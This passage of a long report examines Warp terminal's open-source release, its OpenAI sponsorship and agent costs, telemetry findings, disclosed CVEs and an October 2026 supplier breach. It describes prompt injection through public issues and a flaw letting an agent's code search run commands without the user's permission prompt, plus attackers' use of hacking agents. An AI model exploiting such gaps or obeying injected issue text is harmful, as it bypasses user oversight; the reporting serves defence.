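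The most useful contribution came from nixpulvis, the Alacritty contributor whom Warp had consulted. nixpulvis had been between jobs at the time, was happy to help and had "absolutely no hard feelings". nixpulvis wrote that it was perhaps a missed opportunity, but "that's more on me than them". The contributor also thought more support for Alacritty might be nice, but that money alone wouldn't solve much because the project's contributors disagree about what to work on. Lloyd thanked nixpulvis and offered to sponsor Alacritty.

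It's hard to argue that Warp cheated Alacritty's contributors when the one it dealt with doesn't think so, though one contributor can't forgive Warp on behalf of the rest. A small donation years earlier would have been decent and would have spared the company much of this anger. Warp also chose stricter terms for its own work than Alacritty's. Warp was able to build a closed product on Alacritty, but nobody else may do the same with Warp's client, apart from its interface framework. The same terms also guarantee that users of any future fork can get its source, which Alacritty's licence never did.

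### How Warp makes money from the closed part

Warp's business is open core, which means it gives away part of the product and sells the rest. Individuals and companies with up to ten people pay Warp nothing when they supply their own model. Larger companies that do so need a Business or Enterprise plan, and Warp charges them for the time agents spend working on its systems, though at a much lower rate than when it also supplies the model. Because Warp charges these companies for the harness and the management tools even when someone else provides the AI, it has a commercial reason, besides the engineering work, to keep the server's half of the harness closed.

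Through Oz for OSS, maintainers of popular open-source projects can apply for credits to use Oz. Warp works directly with them to set up the triage and review it uses in its own repository. Maintainers get help they might not be able to afford, and Warp gets publicity and experience with unfamiliar codebases. But a project that relies on Oz to sort its issues depends on a closed service. If the credits stop, the project must pay or rebuild the process with other tools. The public skills would make rebuilding easier, since another agent can follow the same written instructions.

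The Warp Agent CLI, a standalone agent that Lloyd introduced on 4 August, can switch between models, start other agents and send work to the cloud. Someone who prefers another terminal, such as Ghostty, can now become a customer without opening Warp's client. That widens Warp's market, but it also makes the open-source client less important to the company's income.

Warp Factories, which followed on 18 August according to eWeek, is for whole engineering departments. A request might arrive as a message in Slack, the workplace chat program, and a "foreman" agent then passes it along a chain of agents. Warp launched the service to a limited number of companies and offered some of them $10,000 of free use. Warp's *The most flexible way to build your software factory* now advertises Oz as a way to build software factories too, and the company has a guide for customers moving from Oz to Warp Factories.

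Lloyd calls Factories "open, flexible infrastructure", but the software that coordinates them still belongs to Warp and isn't open source. Customers can choose among models and harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. They own their data and can keep the files that define their factory in their own GitHub repository. Warp runs the agents on its own computers by default, though Enterprise customers can run them on theirs.

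A company that leaves Warp could take its agents' instructions, its factory files and its past conversations, but it would need to find or build another system that can use them. Being able to take them is better than being locked in completely, and for many companies it matters more than access to source code. It's a different freedom from the AGPL's, though, because these customers can't copy Factories and run it without Warp.

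### Community in April, central control in November

Lloyd invited the community to help shape Warp in April, and in November he advised engineering managers to "remove some amount of developer choice and variance" from the way agents build software. He wrote that developers have always put together their own tools, but that a company can't manage a hundred private arrangements of models, skills and permissions. Managers might have to take a "firm stand" for shared infrastructure, he wrote.

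Lloyd had practical reasons. One engineer may spend far more on models than another for the same result. Another may install an insecure skill, which an attacker could use to make an agent act with that engineer's access. And colleagues don't benefit from a better way to instruct an agent if it stays on one person's laptop. He conceded that some senior engineers would be right to say they'd get less done at first.

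The two positions are compatible, because in April he was writing about who decides what goes into Warp, and in November about how a company's employees should run their agents. Warp's public repository already resembles the shared system he recommends, since anyone can read its agents' instructions and propose changes to them. A team can shape its own factory together in the same way.

Volunteers who contribute to Warp may write their code with any agent they like, but Lloyd wants Warp's paying customers to limit which agents their own engineers use.

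Warp's commercial incentives conflict to some extent with what volunteers want. Volunteers improve a program for individual developers, and many of them want it to work without an account or a server. Warp increasingly earns its money from managers who want centrally controlled agents in the cloud. It launched Factories as a product separate from the terminal because managing a whole organisation's development was too big a job for one developer's tool. The client may therefore become less important to Warp even as the community gains influence over it.

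Warp can still serve both groups. It made real concessions to individual users when it added customisation in April and a wider choice of models in May. The harness it promised for local models would be a better sign of its priorities, because it would help people who may never pay and would give forks the part that is hardest to build.

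## What OpenAI gives and what it gets

An AI model has to read every issue that a volunteer files with Warp, which costs money. Lloyd told Software Engineering Daily (2026), a podcast for programmers, that OpenAI "pays for the inference for Oz there", meaning in Warp's public repository. OpenAI provides this support as token credits. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge for each token a model reads or writes. Warp can use the credits to run its agents on OpenAI's models, but not to hire reviewers.

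### What the sponsorship covers

Warp called OpenAI the "founding sponsor" in its announcement and the "flagship sponsor" in its press release, and neither title has a fixed meaning. At the time of the release, the agents that manage the repository ran on GPT models, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI also supplied a statement from Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead there, which Warp printed in both documents. Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI was "excited to support experiments" in how AI can help maintainers and contributors work together, but he didn't name Warp or promise anything.

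Neither company has published the main terms:

- how much the credits are worth
- how long OpenAI will provide them
- whether Warp must use GPT models in the repository, or do anything else in return
- whether the credits cover only the public repository or also the staff's other work with Oz

The two companies' wording leaves open whether the sponsorship covers Warp's private work. In its essay on release day, Warp thanked OpenAI for "sponsoring Oz usage at Warp", which could include a great deal of private work. Lloyd's remark on the podcast two weeks later was only about the repository.

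Contributors pay nothing for tokens if Warp agrees to let Oz write a change, but they pay for the tokens themselves if they use their own agent. The sponsorship therefore gives them a financial reason to choose Oz, which uses OpenAI's models.

Inference is only part of the cost. Agents also need cloud machines to build and test the program, which Lloyd says has over a million lines of Rust, and Warp's engineers still review the results. Neither Lloyd nor OpenAI has described any support that would pay for the machines or the engineers' time.

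The arrangement seems to have lasted at least through the summer. In August, Warp still had the note about its founding sponsor near the top of the repository's README and named no other sponsors there.

### What the agents cost to run

An agent uses far more tokens than end up in the code it writes. The model doesn't remember earlier steps, so whenever the agent opens a file or runs a command, the agent sends the model the whole conversation so far. If an agent takes 150 steps to write a feature and the conversation averages 80,000 tokens, the model reads 12 million tokens. Providers usually charge less for text the model has just read and is sent again, and more for text it writes.

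Suppose a new feature needs the following runs, and tokens cost an average of $1 per million:

| Invented run | Steps | Average tokens per step | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 20 | 30,000 | 0.6 million | $0.60 |
| Two spec files | 40 | 50,000 | 2 million | $2.00 |
| Code and tests | 150 | 80,000 | 12 million | $12.00 |
| Three code reviews | 75 | 40,000 | 3 million | $3.00 |
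| Total | 285 | | 17.6 million | $17.60 |

The one real price Warp has shown, $57.55 per pull request on its Factories dashboard, is higher. Lloyd didn't explain what it included, so it is only a rough guide. At that price, having agents implement the 1,300 issues Lloyd found waiting would cost about $75,000. The 300 pull requests that Warp's own factory helped to ship in one late-summer week would cost about $17,300, or about $900,000 over a year at the same pace.

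A startup would notice a bill like that, but one with tens of millions of dollars in venture funding could pay it. OpenAI also reported that Warp's annual recurring revenue grew 35-fold last year and that its enterprise revenue had risen more than 500% since the end of 2025, but it didn't give either amount. Reviewing the changes may well cost Warp more than the tokens do. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, spending an hour on each of those 1,300 changes would cost $130,000. Warp could probably keep its agents running without OpenAI's sponsorship, but most volunteer projects couldn't afford to.

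The credits are more valuable as protection against a bill that outsiders can run up. Anyone can file an issue, and a rejected pull request uses as many tokens as a merged one. Lloyd said that over 500 people had opened contributions by 12 May, and he thought Warp had merged work from about a hundred of them. Some of the rest were presumably still waiting for review. To limit its spending, Warp requires approval before Oz writes code for an outsider and allows contributors only three repeat reviews on request.

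Falling model prices also make a sponsor less necessary. Simon Willison, a developer who maintains a tool for using many AI models, noted that GPT-6 Luna costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Luna. These are OpenAI's smaller models, which may be good enough for sorting issues and finding duplicates. For simple tasks at least, prices have fallen since arionmiles wrote on Hacker News that they expected subsidised prices to end.

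### How it compares with the Codex Open Source Fund

OpenAI also runs the Codex Open Source Fund, a $1 million programme that gives grants of $25,000 in credits for OpenAI's models to open-source projects that use AI in developers' work. The money is enough for 40 grants.

At $57.55 per pull request, one grant would pay for about 434 pull requests, or roughly ten days of the Warp factory's late-summer output. The whole fund would last a little over a year at that rate. The scope of OpenAI's sponsorship is unclear. If it covers all of Warp's use of Oz, it could be worth nearly as much each year as the whole fund, but it might be worth far less if it covers only the public repository.

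The fund has a published size and a standard grant, while Warp's deal is a private arrangement with a venture-backed company that already buys OpenAI's models. OpenAI presumably runs its models for less than it charges, so in both cases the credits cost it less than their face value. Recipients also get used to building on those models.

Credits also can't pay for reviewers, whereas the Zig Software Foundation can hire developers with the $400,000 that Hashimoto pledged.

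### The 30% in OpenAI's customer story

The main figure in OpenAI's promotional May customer story about Warp is that GPT-5.5 used 30% fewer tokens per coding task than GPT-5.4 in Warp's internal benchmarks. OpenAI doesn't describe the tasks or give the share that each model completed, so the newer model could sometimes have used fewer tokens because it stopped without finishing. Lloyd says in the story that OpenAI's models take "fewer tokens and turns to complete the same tasks", but he gives no numbers.

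Using fewer tokens also doesn't always save money. In the invented example above, a 30% reduction would cut the total from 17.6 million tokens to 12.3 million and, at the same price per token, the cost from $17.60 to $12.32. If the newer model cost 43% more per token, the saving would disappear, though the reduction would still be useful if it made the agents faster.

Warp also uses OpenAI's models as judges to grade other models' work in its evaluations. This is common practice, but it means Warp relies partly on its sponsor's products to decide which models are good. A careful comparison between OpenAI's models and a rival's would need a different judge or some human grading.

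GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reports that the company released GPT-5.6 in three versions in July. The GPT-6 family followed. By October, Warp's *Agent model choice* listed 39 individual models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Nine of the 39 came from OpenAI and 14 from Anthropic, and the rest included models from Google, xAI and several open-weight developers.

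That list is for Warp's users and doesn't cover the agents that run the repository. In its August README, Warp wrote only that these agents used "GPT models". It may well have moved them from GPT-5.5 to a newer model, since it had little reason to stay.

### Warp's bigger supplier is Anthropic

Despite OpenAI's sponsorship, 65% of the tokens that Warp's own agent uses go to Claude, according to Anthropic's *Warp rebuilds the terminal for AI coding with Claude*, which also reports that Warp processes 55 billion Claude tokens a day. The case study is promotional and undated, but it cites more than 60,000 GitHub stars, a total Warp hadn't quite reached by 12 May, so Anthropic published it after OpenAI became the sponsor.

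If both figures cover the same use, Warp's agent processes about 85 billion tokens a day, about 30 billion of them with models from OpenAI, Google and other companies. Handling 300 pull requests a week in the repository, at 17.6 million tokens each, would take about 750 million tokens a day, less than 2% of what Warp sends to Claude.

In OpenAI's story about Warp, Lloyd says its models "regularly provide frontier-level intelligence". In Anthropic's, Suraj Gupta, who leads Warp's work on agent quality, says most Warp users believe Claude models are "at the frontier of coding intelligence". Both statements may be true, but they are also what a supplier would want a customer to say. Warp's default choice of model is better evidence, and Anthropic reports that Warp's "auto" mode picks Claude for coding tasks.

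Warp also promoted Claude just before and just after it announced the sponsorship. On 16 April, 12 days before the release, it made Claude Opus 4.7 the default for "auto (genius)", its setting for the most demanding tasks, according to Warp's *Engineering*, an index of its posts. On 13 May, Lloyd appeared with Anthropic's staff in a webinar that Anthropic had advertised as including a live demonstration of Warp's pull request review agent. The webinar's title, which is also the title of Segner's August article, referred to building agents "on Claude", although Warp had just announced that GPT models powered the agents in its repository. Perhaps Warp used Claude for private reviews and GPT for public ones, or could switch the same agent between them. Either way, it evidently hadn't promised to use only OpenAI's models or to avoid promoting a rival's.

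OpenAI may have sponsored Warp partly in the hope of selling it more tokens. If the arrangement persuaded Warp to move a tenth of its 85 billion daily tokens to GPT, at an assumed $1 per million, OpenAI would gain about $3.1 million a year in sales, more than three times the estimated cost of running Warp's factory. OpenAI hasn't given this as a reason, but companies often give customers something free in the hope of selling them more. OpenAI also gets its name at the top of a repository with about 65,000 stars, and a public example of its models handling long tasks.

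Access to the agents' work is probably a smaller benefit. Warp publishes its issues, reviews and many of the agents' sessions, so Anthropic can study how they perform as easily as OpenAI can.

### A sponsor that sells a competing agent

OpenAI and Warp have been partners and potential rivals for years. Warp's first AI feature, which turned English into terminal commands, used an OpenAI service named Codex, a name OpenAI later gave to its coding agent. According to Sequoia Capital, Warp's early users included developers at OpenAI.

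Warp and OpenAI have since moved closer to direct competition. In July, OpenAI merged Codex into its desktop app, which exposed it to more people. In August, Warp released a standalone agent that runs in the same terminals as Codex, and Lloyd promoted it as one that "does what others can't".

On Software Engineering Daily, he had described a less confrontational plan, saying it was more in Warp's interest "to try to be complementary and not purely competitive", and to be a good place to run any agent. He expects the business to depend more on helping companies automate their development than on the agent inside Warp's terminal. But he said that agent still earns Warp "a bunch of revenue". That revenue may fall with each customer who uses Codex instead. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is both a supplier to Warp and a competitor, since it sells Warp its most-used models and makes Claude Code.

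Sam Altman's investment in Warp adds a conflict of interest, because he runs the company that pays for the credits and stands to gain personally if they make Warp more valuable. Warp's press release named him as a backer and OpenAI as the sponsor, but didn't comment on the connection. Neither company has disclosed the size of his stake or whether he had any part in the decision. The sponsorship probably costs OpenAI a trivial amount, but the companies could easily say whether someone else approved the deal, and they should.

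The open-source news site FOSS Force described OpenAI as "another proprietary company, even if it has 'open' in its name". Kilo's *Warp Finally Went Open Source* complained that Warp's preferred way to contribute runs through a closed platform "backed by a single AI provider". Kilo sells a rival coding tool and used the post to advertise it. Part of the post's argument went out of date within weeks, when Warp let people on the free plan use their own model keys.

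Kilo is right about the repository, however. Contributors can write code with Claude or by hand, but Oz reviews it before a Warp engineer does, and Warp runs that review on GPT models. This makes the repository dependent on OpenAI, though Warp could end that by changing the model, and contributors who think a review is wrong can appeal to a person.

The product feature that most suggests OpenAI is using its sponsorship to steer Warp was added on 23 September and lets people use their ChatGPT plan with Warp's agent. It helps OpenAI keep subscribers who prefer Warp to Codex. But Warp's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix from 2 September which shows that people could already connect a subscription from xAI, which doesn't sponsor the repository. Warp doesn't offer the same for consumer Claude plans, but it would need Anthropic's cooperation to do that, so the gap isn't good evidence of favouritism.

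Warp has also kept adding support for agents that compete with Codex. In September and October, it credited volunteers with integrating Grok Build and Muse Code and improving support for Google's Antigravity. Under Warp's rules, Oz would have reviewed each of these changes, so OpenAI's credits probably helped pay for them.

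## Security and user data since the release

Before the release, users objected to typing passwords and other secrets into a terminal whose code nobody outside Warp could read. Outsiders can now search the client for security flaws and check what it sends to Warp's servers. But attackers can also read the code, and they can send text to Warp's agents by filing issues, which anyone can do.

Warp's precautions against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in issues, limit the possible damage but can't rule it out. None of the security problems that Warp has disclosed since April came through the repository's agents.

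Working in public also makes accidental leaks easier. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents put screenshots into public repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. Warp's contributors run a similar risk when they post screenshots, recordings and logs, though the article isn't about Warp.

### Ten flaws fixed within eight days

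On 24 June 2026, ten flaws in Warp's client were added to CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known security flaw a number. vuln.today's *Warpdotdev* lists all ten. Nine are rated High severity (7.0 to 8.9 out of 10) and one is rated Medium. Warp fixed all of them in its 6 May version, eight days after the open-source release. Warp's version numbers contain dates, so anyone can work out how long each flaw had been there.

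| Flaw | Part of Warp | Severity | First affected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-48725 | Clipboard access | 8.1 | April 2021 |
| CVE-2026-48732 | Connections to remote computers | 8.8 | March 2023 |
| CVE-2026-48704 | Links in documents | 8.8 | October 2023 |
| CVE-2026-48731 | Opening files in other editors, on Linux | 7.8 | February 2024 |
| CVE-2026-54699 | Opening web links, when Warp runs in Windows' Linux subsystem | 7.7 | March 2024 |
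| CVE-2026-48720 | Receiving files through the terminal | 8.8 | March 2025 |
| CVE-2026-48703 | The agent's code search | 7.8 | April 2025 |
| CVE-2026-48719 | The menu for switching code branches | 8.0 | August 2025 |
| CVE-2026-48721 | The command-line agent's permissions | 8.6 | October 2025 |
| CVE-2026-54686 | Information about the current session | 4.3 | Not given |

CVE-2026-48703 matters most for Warp's plans because it weakened a safeguard around the agent. By default, Warp asks the user before its agent runs a command, but lets the agent decide whether to read files. According to *CVE-2026-48703 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), Warp applied its file-reading permission to code searches, even though they could run commands. An attacker who influenced what the agent searched for could therefore run commands without Warp asking the user.

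OSV's *CVE-2026-48731* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a fault in how Warp started certain outside editors on Linux. The fault does not involve AI, but it could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. The severity scores for both flaws are based on an attack that requires the user to act first, such as by opening a file.

In the machine-readable version of OSV's *CVE-2026-48703* (2026), the description lists the 6 May version as the fix for the search flaw, but a separate field lists the 13 May version. The researcher who reported the flaw also gives 6 May, so the later date may be a clerical error.

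The oldest flaw, in the clipboard, dates to a version from April 2021, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48725* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. That was a year before Warp's public beta. Of the nine flaws with a known starting version, five had been in the program for more than two years, and the newest was there six months before the release, so outside contributors can't have caused any of them. Agents could have written some of the faulty code, since Warp's staff were already using them by 2025, but the CVE records don't show who or what wrote it.

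### Whether public code helped

The best evidence that it did comes from Albastroiu (2026), in *Command Injection in Warp Terminal*. Albastroiu works for AISafe Labs, which sells automated code audits and ran its product on Warp's newly published code. The events unfolded quickly:

- **28 April:** Warp published the code.
- **1 May:** AISafe reported both the search flaw and the Linux flaw through GitHub's private channel, in line with Warp's *Security Policy*.
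- **4 May:** Warp confirmed both flaws.
- **6 May:** Warp released the fixes.
- **9 June:** Warp and AISafe disclosed the flaws publicly.

AISafe has an obvious interest in telling this story, but it doesn't claim sole credit. Several other researchers independently reported the same flaws, in what Albastroiu calls a "wave of submissions" after the release. Night Wolf's *AI-Assisted Discovery of Command Injection in Warp Terminal*, a security blog post, describes how one of them found the Linux flaw with help from AI.

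Access to the code very likely helped people find the Linux flaw, which had been in the program for over two years. Several people reported it soon after the code was released. Publicity probably also brought in some of the researchers, and skilled people can find flaws in closed programs too.

Making code public doesn't ensure that anyone finds its flaws, however. In *PHP2Shell*, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) used AI to uncover critical, decades-old flaws in PHP, the open-source language behind about 70% of websites. Warp got public code and cheap AI review at the same time, and the AI review may have mattered as much as the public code.

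Attackers can buy or build the same tools. For eight days, anyone could scan a client with at least ten unfixed flaws, and users who were slow to update stayed exposed for longer. Fixes in an open project can also help attackers, because they usually reveal what was wrong. Warp waited until 9 June to publish its advisories, which gave users almost five weeks to update, but someone watching the repository could have worked out at least some of the flaws sooner.

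vuln.today noted that seven of the ten flaws weren't on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have used. That is mildly reassuring, though an attack on one developer's laptop could easily go unnoticed. Warp could also have avoided part of the risk. If an automated tool needed at most three days to find two of these flaws, the company could probably have found them the same way before publishing. On balance, users still seem better off, because the flaws were already in their terminals and Warp fixed them within days of hearing about them.

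### What the client sends to Warp

The client sends three main kinds of data: telemetry, which records how people use the program; account data, such as settings and usage limits; and AI requests. On its *Privacy* documentation page, current in January 2026, Warp promises "complete transparency and control" over data that leaves the user's machine. It lists its telemetry events and says they contain nothing that users wrote. Unless users turn off the "Help improve Warp" setting, it may also collect "AI interactions and console inputs that power our AI features". Warp says it removes passwords and other secrets from all AI interactions and, when telemetry is off, never stores what happens in the console on its servers.

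Some users had already found that the program sent more data than they expected. In August 2025, ykurtov posted *Warp sends a terminal session to LLM without user consent* on Hacker News, reporting an unrequested suggestion from an AI model after a test failed. According to Warp's support bot, a feature named Active AI reads errors, inputs and outputs to suggest next steps. ykurtov, who had started using Warp long before it had such features, called this an enormous breach of trust and removed the program.

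Several people in the thread had little sympathy. One asked why anybody would use an AI terminal for things they didn't want an AI to see, and another pointed out that users can turn the suggestions off. A third replied that they should be off by default, because developers often type secret keys into their commands. (A fourth used the thread to advertise a rival terminal.)

Warp had documented the feature, so it wasn't secret. But Warp's *Privacy Notice* lists Active AI as an example of something users "may choose to enable or use". That wording overstates how much choice users have, because the feature starts working by itself, and ykurtov never knowingly chose it.

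Speedscale, which sells tools for capturing network traffic, used one to examine a Warp version from 1 April 2026. Speedscale's *What the Warp Terminal Sends Home* reports that the client sent Warp every command and its output, the current folder and the computer's name, all linked to the user's account. This happened even with *whoami*, a simple command that prints the user's name. Warp's documentation mentions "console inputs", but a reader could easily take this to mean only what people type when using AI.

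Speedscale then turned off "Help improve Warp" and confirmed that the client stopped sending this data. It also found that Warp wasn't quietly uploading source files. Speedscale doubts that Warp can reliably recognise every secret in a command's output. This is plausible, but Speedscale argues it from general experience and reports no test.

Turning off telemetry doesn't stop AI requests. These contained the user's prompt, recent commands, the project's instruction file for agents, and descriptions of more than 24 skills stored on the computer, some of them for an employer's internal tools. An agent needs some of this to be useful, but the client also sent the skill descriptions to get automatic suggestions, so a user could share them without asking the agent anything.

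The blogger hkalice tested a slightly older version, from 25 March, with telemetry, crash reports and AI all switched off. *The Blind Spot in Warp Terminal’s Network Monitor* reports that the client still kept a permanent connection to Warp's servers open. It also requested information about AI usage limits and the user's GitHub account whenever the user returned to the window. The permanent connection didn't appear in Warp's network log, which Warp describes as showing all communications with outside servers. Speedscale had counted that log in Warp's favour.

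hkalice has no apparent product to sell, but some of the findings sound worse than they are. The list of email addresses, folders and code branches in the post comes from a description of what the connection can carry, and much of that is data the client receives from Warp. hkalice had also left settings sync on, which gives the client a reason to stay in touch. The incomplete log is the more serious problem, because it is the tool Warp offers to people who want to check for themselves.

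| Kind of data | What the tests found | Does turning telemetry off stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Commands, their output, folder and computer name | Yes |
| Account data | Settings, usage limits, GitHub connection | No |
| AI requests | Prompt, recent commands, project instructions, skills | No |

### What the public code can't settle

To test versions from before the release, Speedscale had to redirect the program's traffic through its own computer and decode it, and hkalice had to take the finished program apart with specialist tools. Anyone who reads code can now look up what the client puts in each request, which switch controls it, and which patterns the client uses to recognise secrets. A developer who objects to a request can remove it and build a different version.

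The published code also makes it easier to hold Warp to its promises about the client. If a new version began to ignore the telemetry switch, an outsider could point to the code that caused it. People who install Warp's ready-made download still have to trust that it matches the published code.

Warp's closed server determines what happens to data after it arrives. Nobody outside Warp can check how long the company keeps a command, which employees and suppliers can see it, or whether the company deletes anything. The server also chooses the model in "auto" mode. Speedscale found that Warp had used both OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GLM 5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in one conversation. hkalice found a field that would let the server force telemetry on, but couldn't tell whether Warp uses it, because the public code can show only how the client responds.

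Warp has also begun to store more user data. In July 2025, korgano, in *Quick Cyber Thoughts*, quoted the company as saying that it didn't store AI queries and only passed them on to OpenAI and Anthropic. In a newer version of its privacy page, Warp says it stores transcripts, attachments and other files from factory runs so that customers can inspect them later. Running the agents on a company's own computers doesn't automatically change this. Enterprise customers can use their own storage, but they have to set it up separately for each type of data.

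This is partly a result of moving from a terminal to agents in the cloud. A team needs records to review what an agent did overnight, and anyone who breaks into the system that stores them can read them too.

### The October 2026 breach

On Friday 23 October, Warp discovered that attackers had got in through one of its suppliers. Lloyd publicly described the attack as an "active and narrow-banded exploitation of a vendor in Warp's infrastructure". He said Warp detected it within hours and contained it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a BleepingComputer report, the attackers may have obtained agent traces and telemetry. Warp notified the users it believed were affected, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help investigate, and informed the police.

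Lloyd estimated that the breach affected roughly 1% of users. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой* on the Russian news site SecurityLab, puts this at about 8,000 people, based on Warp's claim of 800,000 users. Warp's other published totals would give between 7,000 and 10,000.

Lloyd also said the attackers had used an "agent swarm", a group of AI agents working together, and a sophisticated technique for gaining further access. At the time, he offered no technical evidence for this, and Warp did not name the supplier or say whether the exposed data included source code, prompts or passwords.

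The missing detail about passwords matters because an agent's trace can record everything the agent read and ran during a task. If a developer asks an agent why a website won't start and the agent opens a settings file containing the database password, the trace may include that password. Warp's removal of secrets should catch some of these cases, but probably not all. Antipov points out that turning off telemetry doesn't delete traces, because Warp stores cloud conversations and agent runs separately to make those features work.

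Another company's breach that month led to this problem. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker used a key that Cursor had given to Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, to open a store of coding agents' traces. Some of the traces contained readable credentials, which led to a tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. Nothing comparable is known to have followed the Warp breach.

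### One of many that autumn

Warp was one of at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents during the month, according to Read and McCarthy (2026) in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*. The others include Fireworks AI, OpenCode, the hosting company Railway, and Zeabur, which is closing because of its breach. Read and McCarthy work for Wiz, which sells security products and benefits from alarm, but their list is based on the companies' own disclosures and press reports.

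In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) found that attackers were mostly hunting for AI model access keys, which are easy to resell. In one case the researchers traced, someone used a stolen key to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. They report that companies had disclosed another 20 related incidents by 23 November. Much of this activity involved ARTEX, an open-source set of hacking agents, but McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating the ARTEX attacks as a single campaign because the attackers are often unconnected.

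The closest parallel to Warp is OpenCode, a coding agent with public code and a hosted service called Console. A week before the Warp breach, attackers broke into an older system and affected 1.4% of Console's users, some of whom kept keys for AI services there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) quotes co-founder Dax Raad as saying that the open-source app and command-line tool weren't affected, because their keys never reach the company. Running an open program locally avoids this kind of breach only if the program keeps its secrets on the user's machine.

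Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks AI had a second incident on 23 October, the day Warp discovered its own, and that it also came through a supplier. No evidence links the two incidents, and with so many breaches in a few weeks, some were bound to fall on the same day.

There is also no evidence that the open-source release led to Warp's breach. The attackers came in through a supplier, and Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or shared dependency behind the October incidents. Public code might help an attacker learn which suppliers a company uses, but Warp already named its crash-reporting and analytics providers in its documentation, and hkalice had found both in the closed program. Warp hasn't identified either as the supplier involved. The agents are a more plausible factor than the licence, but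 only in the sense that Warp held their traces, which a breach could expose.

Railway disclosed much more about its own breach. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026), published within three weeks, gives the times at which the attacker entered and staff noticed, describes two entry points, and says that the attacker decrypted customers' stored settings in at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Warp's October statement included little of this. Warp's users need to know what was in the exposed traces to decide which passwords and keys to replace. Until Warp tells them, those it notified would be wise to replace any that an agent could have read.
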